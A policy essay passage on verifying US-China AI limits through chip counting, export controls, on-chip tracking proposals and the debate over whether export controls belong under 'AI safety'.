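Past technology promises between the US and China have a poor record. During Xi's 2015 visit to the US, both governments promised not to support hacking to steal business secrets for commercial advantage. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* calls the deal short-lived and unenforceable, because it depended on judging "intent" and neither side trusts the other to do that. An agreement to limit dangerous AI would need a more objective test, which is why its supporters rely on counting chips.

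Inspectors would have to count chips very accurately to enforce a limit on AI training. If the two countries banned unsupervised training runs above 10²⁶ calculations, a secret run of that size lasting three months would need roughly 40,000 H200s working at a third of full speed. China owned the equivalent of about 1.9 million H100s at the end of 2025, so it would need to hide only about 2% of its computing power. Inspectors who could account for 95% of it would miss enough for two such runs at once.

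If the limit were 10²⁷ calculations instead, the secret run would need nearly 400,000 chips, a fifth of all the chips China had. That would be much harder to hide, particularly as the chips need fast connections and a lot of electricity. Counting chips is therefore a good check only on the very largest runs, and it gets weaker with time. If the compute needed for a given ability falls fourfold a year, as Amodei guessed, then what takes 10²⁷ calculations now will take 10²⁶ in about 20 months.

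Controls help with this in one way, by keeping chips scarce and creating records. A licence names the buyer, and American rules already require every H200 bound for China to pass through a testing laboratory in the United States. In Gan's model, a rival with less compute also takes longer to catch up in secret, which gives the other side more time to notice.

Controls also make verification harder, because they push Chinese buyers towards chips that American records don't cover. These include smuggled chips, which may provide a third of China's AI compute, and everything Huawei makes. To account for them, inspectors would need Beijing's permission to enter Chinese factories and data centres. Selling China chips under licence is therefore better for verification than a ban, though a ban does more to protect the American lead.

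Some proposals, including one by Hendrycks and his co-authors, would build the checks into the chips, which could let each side monitor the other without sending inspectors everywhere. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require companies to verify that AI chips stay in authorised places, according to Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026).

But Beijing has already objected to the idea. In 2025 the Chinese authorities opened a security inquiry into Nvidia's H20 over suspicions that someone could track the chips or switch them off from abroad. Nvidia denied having any such backdoor. By that September, China's internet regulator had again told companies not to buy Nvidia chips, according to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*. The American bill can only confirm the authorities' suspicions, since it would require part of what they feared. Chinese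 officials might accept a device that their own engineers had helped to design and could take apart, but that would take years of technical cooperation, and Huawei would have to install it too.

McGuire thinks any agreement made now would be impossible to verify. He expects better American models to solve the problem later by detecting violations, but he doesn't explain how a model would find a hidden cluster. Verification may also become harder, because each year that China's factories improve, a larger share of its chips will come from outside the supply chain that American officials can trace.

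### Negotiate first, restrict on refusal

If controls spoil negotiations, Washington could have negotiated before imposing them. After Trump loosened the H200 rules, an Effective Altruism Forum user called alesziegler proposed that the United States first offer China an international framework for regulating AI, and openly name chip controls as the penalty for refusing. Western governments similarly tied their sanctions on Russia to its attack on Ukraine. Washington would try to cripple China's AI industry only if China refused.

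alesziegler accepts that, in theory, the United States might crush its Chinese competitors, feel secure and then regulate its own companies. But if this coercion fails, the two countries are still racing and trust each other less, so the controls may have "poisoned the well" for any later agreement. The proposal also assumes that superintelligence would probably turn out badly whichever country built it, which makes an American lead worth much less.

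Another user replied that no single person chooses the order, so anyone deciding whether to support controls has to allow for many governments and companies following different plans at once. The user thought that an agreed pause was unlikely, that controls would help a great deal without one, and that lifting them unilaterally would hardly make a pause more likely. The two disagreed mainly about the last point. The 2026 record slightly favours the reply, because Washington loosened the controls and Beijing offered no limits on AI in return.

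The proposal's best feature is that it explicitly links the penalty to the offence. Washington's official reasons for the export controls did not include the risk of losing control of AI, so no Chinese promise about AI safety could have ended them. A country that cannot get a penalty lifted has a reason to develop alternatives to what it has been denied. Washington could still fix this without lifting any controls by stating which safety commitments would earn which export licences.

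However, announcing a possible ban before imposing it gives the other side time to stock up. Chinese companies bought almost $18 billion worth of H20 chips while sales were legal. Arms negotiations can last for years, and if the shortest forecasts for dangerous AI are right, a long negotiation would take up the period when controls matter most.

### Are export controls "AI safety"?

Some of the damage to cooperation may come from American researchers calling their work on export controls "AI safety". Zilan Qian objected to this in "Why We Shouldn't Call Export Controls 'AI Safety'". According to Silicon Ranch's reply, *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, Qian described American researchers who told Chinese nationals about this work and expected support, or even help, because they assumed that anyone who cares about human survival must be on their side. Qian thinks that treating export controls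 and AI safety as one cause makes it harder for Americans to work with Chinese counterparts on other safety problems.

The newsletter Silicon Ranch blames a gap in the researchers' reasoning. They argue that because everyone wants to avoid extinction, and fewer owners of powerful AI means less danger, everyone should support the controls. But people can agree that few should own powerful AI and still disagree about who. Controls create winners and losers, so Chinese researchers can't be expected to welcome them. The newsletter still considers the controls part of AI safety because it thinks they reduce the risk.

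Much of this disagreement is about what "AI safety" means. Silicon Ranch uses the term for anything that makes catastrophe less likely, which includes the controls if the arguments for them are right. Qian also takes it to describe the kind of cooperation being offered to Chinese colleagues. A better method for detecting deception in a model helps anyone who uses it, but a chip ban helps a Chinese researcher only if the reduction in everyone's risk outweighs the harm to China, which the researcher may reasonably doubt. Qian's advice is therefore sound even if the controls do lower the risk.

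Silicon Ranch also argues that containment and engagement can go on together because different people do them. RAND and the US government work on controls, while METR and Concordia AI talk to Chinese developers. But this separation is only partial. CAISI is part of the department that runs the export controls, and Anthropic both publishes safety research and campaigns for tighter chip rules. Chinese officials who suspect that American safety experts also want to hold China back can point to these cases.

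Despite the suspicion, a Chinese audience can take a warning about AI seriously from someone who wants to deny China chips. The day after Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, AI Era, an influential account on the Chinese messaging service WeChat, summarised it faithfully and called him "gentle and elegant", according to AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026). This is only one account, and its readers don't set policy.

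Chinese and American researchers can read each other's work more easily than they can meet. Xiao writes that they have fewer and fewer chances to talk directly, and that some worry that taking part in such talks could make later travel more difficult. The international network of government AI safety institutes, which began in November 2024 to share testing methods, did not include China.

Silicon Ranch conceded that there was no clear safety reason to stop China from building frontier models that were still well below a dangerous level. It therefore suggested that Washington ban all chip sales but give Chinese companies broad access to rented compute, with checks for dangerous work. Renting would also avoid some of the trouble with tracking devices inside China, because the owner of a data centre can monitor a customer's use and cut it off. The newsletter admitted that Beijing would probably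 find the offer condescending. China would also have to accept dependence on foreign machines. In November 2026 Washington did the opposite, keeping the H200 on sale and restricting the rental of compute.
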